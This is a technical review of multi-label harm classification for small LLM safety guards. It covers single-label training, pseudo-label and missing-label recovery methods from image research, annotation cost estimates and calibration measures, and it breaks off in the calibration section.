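A small guard trained on one harm per text can block harmful prompts about as often as the much larger model that labelled its data. It is less clear how well such a guard identifies a second harm in the same text. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained six small guards on single labels and tested them on texts that also had single labels, so their tests could not measure this. Kou and colleagues also trained on one label per text, but tested on texts with all their labels, so their results can show which harms a guard trained this way misses.

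### Small guards that copied Llama Guard

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues built the six guards to run safety checks on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics card. They collected about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets and labeled them with Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters. They then trained smaller models to reproduce those labels, a method called distillation. The largest of these models, a version of Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters, writes its answer as text, as Llama Guard does. The others give each of seven categories its own yes-or-no score.

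Only 13 of the unsafe training labels named two categories, probably not just because few prompts involved more than one harm. The data included BeaverTails, whose human annotators often marked several harms. Those annotators saw questions together with answers, while Llama Guard saw only the prompts, but it is unlikely that every overlap was in the answers. The training labels came from Llama Guard, and the datasets' original labels were used only to check them.

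Two details of the method also affect the count. Llama Guard 3 uses a longer list of hazards, which the study merged into seven categories. If it marked a prompt for both violent crime and weapons, the student was trained on only the label "physical harm". The study also added the code for sensitive information to 1,711 synthetic texts containing personal data, because Llama Guard often missed it. This correction kept any existing codes, so it may have produced some of the 13 double labels.

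The training data is enough to explain why the Qwen student never named two categories on the test set, but the way language models write lists may contribute. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* that language models writing several labels one after another tend to suppress all but one at each step. A deployer who looks at the probabilities for the first category code may therefore see almost no sign of a second harm, even if the model would go on to name it.

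### Extra categories that the test can't grade

The student models with sigmoid outputs sometimes predicted two or three categories, but the single-label test set can't show whether the extra ones were correct. A guard that correctly detected both fraud and a threat would get the same score as one that correctly detected fraud but wrongly flagged a threat.

The test labels have another weakness. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues converted them from the categories of five public benchmarks to their own seven, but didn't measure how often a person would agree with the result.

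A small review could measure the precision of the extra categories, meaning how often they are correct. DistilBERT, a student with 66 million parameters, returned 4,504 unsafe verdicts. If it assigned several categories as often as the sigmoid students did (in 4.5% to 8.2% of unsafe verdicts), between about 200 and 370 of its verdicts would have more than one, few enough for two or three people to read and judge. To measure recall, the reviewers would also have to look for second harms in prompts to which the guard assigned only one category.

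### Better at blocking than at naming

The Qwen student blocked 70.8% of the harmful prompts and DistilBERT blocked 77.1%, compared with 73.6% for Llama Guard 3. DistilBERT's higher rate had a cost, since it also blocked 10.3% of the harmless prompts, against 3.8% for the Qwen student and 4.8% for Llama Guard. Like Llama Guard, both students were weaker at naming the category. These are the F1 scores on the 1,176 prompts with the most even spread of categories:

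| Category | Test prompts | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen student | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.703 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.482 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.416 | 0.366 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.323 |
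| Average (macro-F1) | 1,176 | 0.556 | 0.503 | 0.500 |

Blocking rates aren't directly comparable with F1 scores, because F1 also penalises false alarms. The verdicts' own F1 scores, calculated from the published precision and recall, are 0.83 for the Qwen student and 0.87 for DistilBERT. These scores cover the full test set, where high precision is easy to achieve because 91% of the prompts are harmful, but the gap is too large for this to explain fully.

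Single-label training is probably not the main cause either. When the guards misclassified a harmful prompt, they usually labeled it safe instead of choosing the wrong category. Missing labels can cause that error in a guard with sigmoids by pushing the scores of overlapping harms below the threshold. But Llama Guard and the Qwen student, which classify a prompt as safe or unsafe before naming a category, missed harmful prompts at similar rates. Most of the students' misses therefore more likely come from prompts that are also hard for Llama Guard.

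### "Harmful advice" as part of another harm

Harmful advice was one of the weakest categories, with an F1 of only about 0.20 and a recall near 0.14 on the full test set. The guards usually called these prompts safe or labelled them as illicit acts. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the category is badly defined. In their view, advice is a modifier of another harm, so a request for tips on laundering money belongs under money laundering. They would limit the category to specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, and label everything else by the act that the advice concerns.

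Their main evidence is that student models of very different sizes all failed on this category. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the students all learned from the same teacher and would probably share its failures. They may also have had almost no training examples of the broader definition. Llama Guard's closest code covers only specialised advice, so its labels presumably left out advice about committing crimes, which some of the test labels included. This would also explain why the scores were better on the 1,176 prompts in the table, whose labels follow the narrower definition.

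The proposed change would make single-label annotation more consistent by removing an overlap from the taxonomy. With multi-label annotation, the developer could keep both labels and count money-laundering tips as both harmful advice and an illicit act. Keeping both would suit a deployer who wants to block instructions for a crime but allow discussion of it. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues say a guard can learn genuine multi-label behaviour only if someone relabels the data and judges each category independently.

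### One label for training, all labels for testing

Kou and colleagues built three datasets: Q-A-MLL contains provocative user prompts, R-A-MLL contains chatbot responses to such prompts, and H-X-MLL contains prompts from online sources. For each of the 88,762 training texts, one of six annotators chose the most salient of 15 harm categories. For each validation and test text, ten annotators independently marked every category that applied. A majority vote decided the final labels, so a harm that only four of the ten noticed would be left out.

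The paper reports 15,063 validation and test texts with 24,034 labels, or about 1.6 labels per text. However, the sizes it lists for the validation and test sets add up to 10,000. If all 24,034 labels belong to those 10,000 texts, the average is 2.4.

The quality of the labels is also uncertain. If ten people each read all 15,063 texts at ten seconds per text, each would need about 42 hours, so the 60-minute session in the recruitment form can't have been the whole job. All 16 annotators were men from the same country with a background in machine learning, and most were not native English speakers. Some of the published examples look mislabeled. A racist question comparing the intelligence of two ethnic groups has "adult content" among its correct labels, although nothing in it is sexual.

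### The pseudo-label method and its results

Kou and colleagues tried to recover the missing training labels with pseudo-labels, which are labels that a program guesses and the training then treats as real. Their method, LEPL-MLL, has three parts:

1. It gives each training text a soft score for every category and makes the scores of similar texts more alike. A threat that an annotator labelled only as hateful can then gain a score for physical harm from similar threats.
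2. It turns the highest scores into pseudo-labels, with the number for each category set by its frequency in the validation data. If 10% of the validation texts involve physical harm, the top 10% of the training texts for that category become positive examples.
3. It adjusts the classifier using how often each pair of categories occurs together in the validation data.

The table shows mean average precision with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, as the underlying classifier. SLDRO, an earlier method for training on averaged annotator scores, was the strongest competitor on all three datasets. The last four rows show the scores as Kou and colleagues added each part of their method.

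| Method | Q-A-MLL | R-A-MLL | H-X-MLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain binary cross-entropy | 0.238 | 0.106 | 0.093 |
| SLDRO | 0.445 | 0.298 | 0.168 |
| "Base" | 0.437 | 0.280 | 0.155 |
| With similar texts | 0.463 | 0.287 | 0.178 |
| With category frequencies | 0.483 | 0.291 | 0.191 |
| With co-occurrence (full method) | 0.503 | 0.306 | 0.206 |

The full method more than doubles the score of plain cross-entropy on every dataset. However, the plain classifier seems to have barely learned anything on two of them, R-A-MLL and H-X-MLL, so the gap doesn't measure the damage done by single labels. A classifier that ranks texts at random has an average precision for each category roughly equal to the share of texts in that category. With 1.6 labels per text and 15 categories, that share averages 0.11, which is about what the plain classifier scores on those two datasets.

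The one-error scores on H-X-MLL support the same conclusion. One-error is the share of texts for which the highest-ranked category is wrong. Plain cross-entropy scored exactly 0.2894 with all three underlying models, and several other methods had the same score, probably because they all ranked the same category first for every text. Their first choice was correct for 71.1% of texts. LEPL-MLL's was correct for 72.7%, so it was hardly better than always giving the most common answer.

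The rule for choosing the final version of each classifier may have contributed. Kou and colleagues kept the version whose first choice was most often correct on the validation data. On H-X-MLL, a classifier that always gives the same answer does well on that measure, so the rule could select a version that had learned little beyond that answer.

Most of the improvement over plain cross-entropy is also present before any of the three parts is added. On Q-A-MLL, "Base" scores 0.437, and the three parts together add 0.066. The ablation doesn't define "Base", but it can't be the plain classifier, which scored 0.238. Whatever accounts for that 0.199 difference raises the score more than the pseudo-labels do.

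SLDRO is a fairer comparison. LEPL-MLL beats it by 0.058 on Q-A-MLL, 0.039 on H-X-MLL and 0.008 on R-A-MLL. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smallest difference could easily be chance. With GPT-2 as the underlying model, LogitCLIP had a higher mean average precision than LEPL-MLL on R-A-MLL, at 0.276 against 0.271, although Kou and colleagues say that their method always has the highest.

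LEPL-MLL also uses category frequencies and co-occurrences from fully labelled validation data, which a classifier trained only on single labels lacks. For H-X-MLL, ten annotators judged each of the 2,000 validation texts, so the validation labels took more work than the training labels, with 20,000 multi-label judgements compared with 10,000 single choices. A useful control would have added the validation texts, with all their labels, to the training data of the competing methods.

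### Large language models as competitors

LEPL-MLL scored higher than seven language models that were given instructions but not trained on the task. On Q-A-MLL, it scored 0.50, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.22 for DeepSeek. On R-A-MLL, its lead over GPT-4o was much smaller, at 0.31 to 0.27. These models are old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

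The metric, average precision, also put the language models at a disadvantage. Kou and colleagues converted the language models' answers to yes or no for each category, while their own classifier gave scores that could rank texts from most to least likely. Suppose a category applies to 10% of the texts, and a language model flags 60% of those with a precision of 0.70. With the usual treatment of ties, its average precision is $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.1$, or 0.46. A classifier that flagged the same texts but ranked the correct ones first would score about 0.6 or more. Kou and colleagues could have made the comparison fairer by using F1 or by asking the language models for a probability for each category.

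### What the theorem proves

Kou and colleagues also present a theorem that pseudo-labels lead to an expected error no higher than that of single labels. It depends on $\xi$, the highest probability, over all texts and categories, that a training label is wrong. They take from earlier work a number of training examples that is enough to keep the error below a chosen level. Apart from some terms that change little, this number is proportional to

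$$\frac{1}{\log\frac{2}{1+\xi}}$$

If annotators choose at random between two harms, each has a 50% chance of being left out, so $\xi$ is 0.5. If pseudo-labels reduced $\xi$ to 0.25, the required number of examples would fall by 39%.

But the proof assumes that pseudo-labels are at least as reliable as single labels, and a developer would mainly want to know whether that is true. Pseudo-labels can be less reliable, for example if the program copies a label between texts that share vocabulary but not intent.

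Even if the assumption is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a lower guarantee for pseudo-labels doesn't prove a lower error. The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, and a method may need far fewer.

The formula also gives no finite bound for some common labelling rules. If annotators always choose violence over fraud, the fraud label is always missing from texts with both harms. Then $\xi$ is 1, the logarithm is zero, and no finite number of examples is enough. The same happens if pseudo-labels are always wrong about even one kind of text. Any support for the method therefore has to come from the experiments.

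### Has anyone compared one label with all labels?

No published study seems to have trained the same guard on the same texts twice, once with one label per text and once with all of them. Kou and colleagues came close by testing LEPL-MLL with 10% to 50% of the correct labels on Q-A-MLL. It improved steadily as the share rose, but they didn't test it with more than half the labels. It also isn't clear which texts they used for training, because only the validation and test texts had complete labels.

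An earlier study of harmful dialogue has the same gap between training and test labels. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-label Malevolence Detection in Dialogues through Multi-faceted Label Correlation Enhancement*, trained classifiers on utterances that each had only one of 18 labels, such as "blame", "violence" or "self-hurt". They then paid three workers to relabel each utterance in the validation and test sets with every category that applied. Of the 2,098 malevolent utterances, 952 (45.4%) had two to four labels.

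The standard classifier, a version of BERT, had a precision of 67.7% and a recall of only 33.6%. The 1,397 malevolent test utterances have 2,156 labels, so even a perfect classifier that named one category per utterance would find only 65% of the labels. Other causes, including ordinary mistakes, must explain the rest of the shortfall. The Jaccard score was 40 for utterances with one label and 12 for those with two. Correctly naming one of two labels and nothing else would score about 50, so the classifier often failed to name either. Utterances with two labels may be harder to classify, and without a version of the classifier trained on all labels, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop comes from the training data.

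The best controlled comparison is about images. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* describes experiments on four image collections with complete labels. The researchers kept one correct label per training image, chosen at random, and trained the same network on different versions of the data. The test labels were always complete. These are the mean average precision scores, in percent, when they trained the whole network with binary cross-entropy:

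| Collection | All labels | One correct label and all true zeros | One correct label and zeros everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (20 classes) | 89.1 | 87.1 | 85.1 |
| COCO (80 classes) | 75.8 | 70.5 | 64.1 |
| NUS-WIDE (81 classes) | 52.6 | 46.9 | 42.0 |
| CUB (312 bird attributes) | 32.1 | 21.3 | 19.1 |

The last column corresponds to ordinary single-label training, which counts any unrecorded harm as absent. In the middle column, the training ignores missing labels. For COCO, the total drop is 11.7 points, of which 5.3 come from having fewer positive examples and 6.4 from treating missing labels as zeros. A developer might avoid the 6.4-point drop without collecting more labels, if the training could identify which zeros are unreliable.

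The losses were smaller when the researchers trained only the network's final layer. For COCO, the difference between training on all labels and training on one label fell from 11.7 points to 7.7. The researchers suggest that wrong zeros do more damage when they can also change the features the network uses to recognise objects. This matters for guards because developers often train the whole model.

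These results make it more likely that Kou and colleagues' plain classifier had a training problem. On images, training with the same loss function and one label per example lowered scores by 4 to 13 points, but the classifiers still ranked images far better than chance on the first three collections.

A guard could lose more or less mean average precision than an image classifier. The classifier lost only 4 points on PASCAL VOC, the image dataset whose number of classes is closest to that of a typical harm taxonomy. But the researchers chose which label to keep at random, and they call this an oversimplification because annotators have preferences. If annotators nearly always label violent fraud as violence, a guard may see too few of these texts labelled as fraud to learn that the two harms can occur together. Mean average precision also doesn't measure how many second harms a guard would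 miss at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

### The missing experiment

The data for a direct test on guards already exists. BeaverTails would be one choice, and *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) lists 28 English datasets suitable for training multi-label hate speech classifiers. A researcher could take one dataset with complete labels, make several copies and remove labels from them in different ways:

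| Labels in the training copy | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|
| Every harm | The best result with this data and model |
| One random harm, with the other harms ignored | The cost of having fewer positive examples |
| One random harm, with the other harms marked 0 | The additional cost of false zeros |
| One harm chosen by a written order of priority | The effect of a fixed rule |
| The harm that a human annotator considers most salient | The effect of real annotators' preferences |

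Every copy of the guard would need the same texts, model and training settings, and several training runs to show how much the results vary by chance. The test texts would need complete labels from people who hadn't seen the guards' answers. Results for texts with one harm and texts with several should be reported separately, since an average could hide a large drop in performance on texts with several. It would also help to separate texts whose labels overlap by definition, such as hate and hateful threats, from texts that contain two distinct harms.

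Developers who label with language models could run a simpler version of this test. Zaratiana and colleagues could send their unsafe texts to GPT-4.1 again, ask for every category that applies, and retrain GLiGuard with no other changes. Comparing GLiGuard with PolyGuard can't replace this test, because the two guards differ in their models and taxonomies as well as their labels.

The results should include a ranking measure and the recall of second harms at a fixed threshold. If the guard trained on single labels ranks texts as well as one trained on multiple labels but misses more harms at a threshold of 0.5, a deployer may be able to catch them by lowering the thresholds. If it also ranks texts worse, changing the thresholds won't fully fix the problem, and the developer will need better training labels or a method that compensates for missing labels.

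## Can missing harm labels be recovered without labelling everything again?

A developer can recover some missing labels and limit the damage from the rest, but how well this works depends on how annotators chose the label they recorded. Most of the research is on images and is called single positive learning. The developer knows that one category is present and treats the rest as unknown rather than absent. In the neighbour prompt's single-label row, the 1 would stay and the fourteen zeros would be marked unknown.

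The recorded labels alone can't resolve those question marks. The landlord prompt would have the same labels whether or not its harms overlapped. The labels also can't show which harms occur together, because no text has two recorded harms. Zhao and Gomes (2021), in *Evaluating Multi-label Classifiers with Noisy Labels*, warn that classifiers designed to learn which labels occur together overfit wrong labels especially easily. Any method of recovering the missing labels therefore needs other information, such as a sample with complete labels, an assumption about how networks learn, or a second model.

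### The "assume negative" loss

The usual starting point is to put a zero wherever a label is unknown. With $f_i$ as the score for category $i$, $r$ as the recorded category and $L$ as the number of categories, the loss for one text is

$$-\frac{1}{L}\Big[\log f_r + \sum_{i \neq r} \log(1-f_i)\Big]$$

This is ordinary binary cross-entropy on a single-label row, and *Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning* (2025) still calls it the common strategy. Twelve of the neighbour prompt's fourteen assumed zeros are correct, but the other two penalise the guard for correctly giving a high score. Before the division by $L$, a score of 0.05 for physical harm adds 0.05 to the loss, a score of 0.9 adds 2.30 and a score of 0.99 adds 4.61. The slope of this penalty with respect to the raw score equals the score, so training pushes down a correct 0.9 eighteen times as hard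 as a 0.05 for a harm that is absent.

Leaving the unknown categories out of the loss doesn't work either. An image classifier with no confirmed negatives can then reach a loss of zero by predicting every category for every image. A guard also trains on safe texts, whose zeros are mostly right, so it would still learn to separate safe from harmful. But it could give every harmful text a high score in every category, because no training example would show that a fraudulent text isn't violent.

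### Softer zeros and label counts

*Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* tests several compromises. The simplest multiplies the penalty for each assumed zero by $1/(L-1)$, so that with fifteen categories the fourteen zeros together count as much as the one recorded harm. If annotators had picked one of the neighbour prompt's harms at random, the score that minimises the total penalty would rise from 0.33 to 0.88 for each of them. But the score for a harm that applies to only 10% of similar texts, and that annotators always record when it applies, would also rise, from 0.10 to 0.61, and pass a threshold of 0.5.

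Label smoothing replaces each 1 with 0.95 and each 0 with 0.05, so pushing a score all the way to zero no longer lowers the training loss. It barely changes the best possible scores (0.35 instead of 0.33 for the neighbour prompt), so any benefit must come from a better ranking of texts.

Another compromise trains on the recorded positives alone, but adds a penalty when the classifier's scores for a batch of images imply more or fewer labels per image than the known average. An extended version, called ROLE, also keeps an estimate of whether each category applies to each image, and trains the classifier and the estimates to match each other. The researchers reason that because networks fit correct labels faster than random ones, the classifier and the estimates should agree most easily on correct labels.

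They compared these losses on a ResNet-50, a standard image network. The scores are mean average precision, in percent, after training the whole network with one randomly kept label per image:

| Loss | PASCAL VOC | COCO | NUS-WIDE | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 89.1 | 75.8 | 52.6 | 32.1 |
| Assume negative | 85.1 | 64.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| Down-weighted zeros | 86.5 | 64.8 | 46.3 | 20.3 |
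| Smoothed labels | 86.7 | 66.9 | 44.9 | 17.9 |
| Expected label count | 85.5 | 63.3 | 46.0 | 20.0 |
| ROLE | 87.9 | 66.3 | 43.1 | 15.0 |
| Smoothed labels, final layer first | 86.5 | 69.2 | 50.5 | 16.6 |
| ROLE, final layer first | 88.2 | 69.0 | 51.0 | 16.8 |

The last two rows come from training only the network's final layer for the first few passes through the data. This raised the COCO score by 2.3 points with smoothing and 2.7 with ROLE, and it is easy to try on a guard. No method came close to full labels on CUB, where an image has over 30 attributes, so single-label annotation discards nearly all of them. Harm data is much closer to the other three collections in this respect.

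These experiments used more than one label per image in two places. The researchers calculated the average number of labels per image from the complete training labels, although a guard developer could estimate the average for texts by fully labelling a few hundred of them. The researchers also chose their training settings using a fully labelled validation set, which had about 16,400 images for COCO.

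A single average also hides large differences between categories. Most methods assume that all categories are equally common, according to *Can Class-Priors Help Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning?*, which proposes estimating a separate frequency for each. Assuming equal frequencies would fit harm data badly, since BeaverTails annotators marked violence about 48 times as often as child abuse.

### Ignoring suspiciously large losses

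*Large Loss Matters in Weakly Supervised Multi-Label Classification* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) finds the wrong zeros by tracking the loss on each label during training. Networks tend to fit correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later. On COCO, 83% of the wrong zeros had their highest loss after the first pass through the data, compared with 17% of the correct zeros. A large loss on an assumed zero after the first pass is therefore a sign that the zero is wrong.

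The method trains normally for one pass. It then leaves out the assumed zeros with the largest losses, and the share it leaves out grows by 0.2 percentage points with each further pass. Two variants change those zeros to ones, either for the current step only or permanently. On COCO, leaving the zeros out raised the score from 64.1 to 71.0, compared with 78.0 when training with all labels, and the variants did almost as well. Permanent changes were the most accurate but didn't give the best score, perhaps because each mistake stayed in the data.

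Kim and colleagues also tested OpenImages, a dataset with naturally incomplete labels (less than 1% are recorded). Treating missing labels as negatives scored 82.0 and the best large-loss method scored 82.6, while down-weighting scored 77.0 and smoothing 75.0. Methods that help when researchers delete labels artificially can therefore lower scores on real data.

One of their results favours single-label annotation. With one label per image, every method they tested beat a network trained on complete labels for a tenth of the images. But the comparison counts each of COCO's 80 yes-or-no entries as a label. An annotator who has already read a text can tick a second harm with very little extra work, so labelling a text fully takes far less than 80 times as much work as labelling it once. The result therefore doesn't show that developers should label many texts once rather than a few texts fully.

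### Pseudo-labels from a teacher

Pseudo-labels, like those in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models*, can also come from a separate teacher model. *Pseudo Labels for Single Positive Multi-Label Learning* (Arroyo, 2023) tests the simplest version. The teacher learns from single labels, every score above a threshold becomes a 1, and a new student network trains on the result. This did better than assuming that missing labels are negative, but not as well as the best existing method. The teacher needs to be trained with one of the repaired losses. If it learned from assumed zeros, its score for each label would approach the probability that the label was the one picked. Those probabilities sum to 1, so no two can exceed 0.5. Arroyo's thresholds began at 0.55, so at most one label per example would pass.

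A teacher model with outside knowledge can recover more of the missing labels. *More Reliable Pseudo-labels, Better Performance* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a written description. The method runs CLIP on the whole image and on overlapping patches, changing the patches between passes to give it several chances to detect a small object. On COCO, the method scored 73.5, compared with 64.9 when missing labels were treated as negatives and 76.8 with all labels. On PASCAL VOC, it scored 90.5, compared with 89.4 with all labels.

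The COCO pseudo-labels were correct 85% of the time but found only 25% of the missing labels in an average pass. A cautious teacher can therefore be useful even if it misses most second harms. But CLIP's choice of labels accounts for only part of the improvement. When Tran and colleagues turned randomly chosen zeros into ones, the COCO score still rose to 67.5, presumably because the network became less certain about zeros in general. CLIP's labels raised it to 71.9 with the ordinary loss, and a loss that treats pseudo-labels as less reliable than real ones added the last 1.6 points. Random labels lowered the score on CUB from 18.3 to 10.7, so a developer should use them only as a control.

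Xu, Qiao and colleagues (2022), in *One Positive Label is Sufficient*, claim to prove that one label per example is enough. Their formula has the same target as training on complete labels, but it contains the marginal probability of every category, which the classifier is supposed to learn. They estimate those probabilities from similar examples, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. In the comparison by Tran and colleagues, the method scored 63.3 on COCO, slightly below treating missing labels as negative.

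### When the recorded label isn't a random pick

Nearly all of these results depend on researchers having kept one label at random. *Understanding Label Bias in Single Positive Multi-Label Learning* (Arroyo, Perona and Cole, 2023) instead made large objects, central objects or frequently mentioned kinds of object more likely to keep their labels. Favouring large objects lowered COCO scores by an average of 7.3 points across four methods. When labels were kept at random, smoothing scored 2.5 points higher than assuming missing labels were negative, but this advantage disappeared when large objects were favoured. The ranking of the methods otherwise changed little.

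Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Beyond the Obvious*, go further and always keep the most prominent label. They define prominence in three ways: the largest object, the class that a classifier is most confident about, or the class that best matches the image according to CLIP. The table compares the best repair in each study on COCO and shows how much of the gap between assumed negatives and full labels it closed:

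| Study | Label kept | All labels | Assumed negatives | Best repair | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* | Random | 75.8 | 64.1 | 69.2 | 44% |
| Kim and colleagues | Random | 78.0 | 64.1 | 71.0 | 50% |
| Tran and colleagues | Random | 76.8 | 64.9 | 73.5 | 73% |
| Jin and colleagues | Best CLIP match | 79.2 | 62.7 | 70.8 | 49% |
| Jin and colleagues | Most confident class | 79.2 | 56.3 | 69.8 | 59% |
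| Jin and colleagues | Largest object | 79.2 | 46.1 | 58.4 | 37% |

Keeping only the largest object's label nearly tripled the gap that Tran and colleagues started with, and the newest method closed little more than a third of it. Jin and colleagues suggest this is because the handbags that lose their label tend to be small or half hidden, so the labelled ones are poor examples for finding the rest. *One Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), which introduced this version of the problem, argues on theoretical grounds that it is harder than the version with randomly picked labels because some of the annotation bias cannot be removed.

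A guideline that ranks harms has the same effect on text. If annotators always put violence before fraud, every text labelled as fraud is non-violent. The guard can then learn "violent texts are not fraud" as easily as a true pattern, so looking for large losses may not find the missing fraud labels. If annotators instead picked one of the applicable harms at random, a text wrongly marked as not fraud would conflict with the labels on similar texts.

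### What relabelling did for ImageNet

*Re-labeling ImageNet* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used a stronger classifier to relabel all 1.28 million training images. Five human experts had needed over three months to label 2,000 images fully. The classifier took about 10 hours on a graphics card, roughly 3% of the time needed to train one ResNet-50.

The new labels differ from the originals in two ways. They divide the probability among several classes, and they are localised, meaning that each part of the image has its own labels. Localisation matters because training uses random crops, and a crop from a picture labelled "ox" may show only the barn behind it. Yun and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each combination:

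| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% |
| New, one per image | 77.5% |
| New, one per region | 78.4% |
| New, several per image | 78.5% |
| New, several per region | 78.9% |

Replacing human labels with machine labels did not improve accuracy by itself. Allowing several labels added 1.0 point and localising them added 0.9, but together they added only 1.4 because both correct some of the same errors. For a guard that reads whole texts, the 1.0-point gain is more relevant. But it only measures how often the top answer matched ImageNet's original single label, so it doesn't show that the network got better at naming a second object.

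The teacher's quality mattered more than the format. When a much weaker classifier supplied the labels, accuracy fell to 76.1%, below the result with the original labels.

The strong teacher was itself trained on ImageNet's single labels. Yun and colleagues explain that it can still learn both labels for a picture of an ox and a barn if annotators are inconsistent. When half of the similar pictures are labelled "ox" and half "barn", the teacher minimises its loss by giving each label 0.5. If a guideline always put oxen before barns, the teacher would learn to give "ox" 1 and "barn" 0, and the second label would be lost.

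### One yes-or-no question per category

A developer of a text guard can use a general language model as the teacher. For each harmful text and each category that the annotator didn't record, a program sends the model the text and the category's definition, and asks whether the category applies. The program records "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. If the probabilities of the two words are close, it can leave the label blank and exclude it from the loss. The program can add implied labels without asking the model, such as "hate" for every hateful threat.

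Asking about each category separately keeps the categories from competing. Ma and colleagues found that a model writing a list of labels tends to suppress all but one at each step. The category definitions may need editing first, because under Llama Guard's original guideline for criminal planning, the model would have to answer "no" whenever another harm applies.

The number of questions is the number of texts multiplied by the number of categories. Safe texts don't need any, since all their zeros are correct if the verdict is. Suppose that a dataset has 100,000 texts, of which 30,000 are unsafe:

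| Harm categories | Questions for all texts and categories | Questions for unsafe texts and unrecorded categories |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 700,000 | 180,000 |
| 14 | 1,400,000 | 390,000 |
| 28 | 2,800,000 | 810,000 |

If each question takes 500 tokens (word pieces), including 300 for the definition and instructions, then 14 categories require 700 million tokens for the whole dataset or 195 million for the unsafe texts. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that is $700 or $195. Putting all the definitions into one request per text would lower the $195 only to about $123, because the definitions make up most of the input. Definition length affects the cost more. With definitions of 5,000 tokens, closer to Cisco's 300-line one for harassment, labelling the unsafe texts would cost about $2,000. At the 8 cents per item that MetaHarm's crowdworkers earned, having one person tick every category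 that applies to each of the same 30,000 texts would cost $2,400.

Harmful texts wrongly marked safe would be skipped and left with zeros in every category. This could happen often if a developer relied on Llama Guard 3's verdicts, since it missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts in the distillation study. Asking the questions about a few thousand texts marked safe would show how common the problem is.

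### Auditing a sample by hand

Reviewers should check both the model's "yes" and "no" answers, without seeing which it gave. Suppose the model answers "yes" to 19,500 of the 390,000 questions. Adding these labels would raise the average to 1.65 per unsafe text, close to the figure for BeaverTails. Reviewers check 300 of the new labels and find 255 correct, so precision is 85%, give or take 4 points. They also check 500 of the "no" answers and find 5 wrong.

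An error rate of 1% across 370,500 "no" answers implies about 3,700 missed harms. The new labels include about 16,600 correct ones, which puts recall near 82%. Because the error rate is based on only 5 errors, its 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3%, and recall could be between 66% and 93%. Reviewers can narrow this range by sampling more heavily from "no" answers that were close to "yes", then weighting the results to match the full set.

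The model can also be usually wrong in one category even when its overall precision is high. Checking about 50 "yes" answers per category would measure each category's precision to within 10 percentage points, if that precision is around 85%. For 14 categories, that is 700 answers, or about six hours of work at half a minute each.

### Teachers that name only one harm

A teacher model can pass on its tendency to give each text only one label. In the distillation study, Llama Guard 3 almost never listed two categories, and the student that writes its answer as text never did. Yes-or-no questions don't guarantee a better result if the model answering them is a guard trained on one harm per text, because it may have learned that a violent text is not also fraud.

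Before paying for the full run, a developer can test whether the teacher model usually finds both harms in a text that contains two. A hundred texts that people have marked for two distinct harms are enough. The test should include the pairs that the original guideline ranked, such as violence and criminal planning, because the old data consistently leaves out one label from each of those pairs.

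## Do category scores mean what they say?

A deployer who sees a score of 0.7 for physical harm will probably assume that about 70% of texts with that score involve physical harm. Calibration is how closely scores match these frequencies. A guard trained with one harm label per text can do well on a calibration test and still give scores that are far too low, because the test labels leave out the same harms as the training labels.

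### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration, evaluators usually sort texts into bins by score. In each bin, they compare the average score with the share of texts that have the category. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of texts in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{average score}_b - \text{share with the category}_b\,\big|$$

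Suppose a guard scores 100 texts for physical harm:

| Score range | Texts | Average score | Texts with physical harm | Share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 50 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.34 to 0.66 | 20 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 30 | 0.90 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.11, or 11%. For verdicts, evaluators usually bin texts by the guard's confidence in its chosen answer, "safe" or "unsafe", and compare that confidence with the share of correct answers in each bin.

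A low ECE doesn't make a guard useful. Physical harm is present in 31 of these 100 texts, so a guard that scored every text 0.31 would have an ECE of zero. A low ECE is even easier to get in rare categories. Self-harm appeared in 0.04% of the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, so a guard that always scored it 0 would have an ECE of 0.04% on those prompts.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gives real examples from tests of general-purpose language models on seven safety benchmarks. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo 2 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items, more than any other. Llama 3.1 had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones, because it confidently flagged nearly everything.

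### Where the scores come from

For a guard that writes its answer, evaluators apply softmax to only the raw scores of the words "safe" and "unsafe" at the first step. Guards with sigmoids, such as Deng and colleagues' DuoGuard, compute a number for each category directly.

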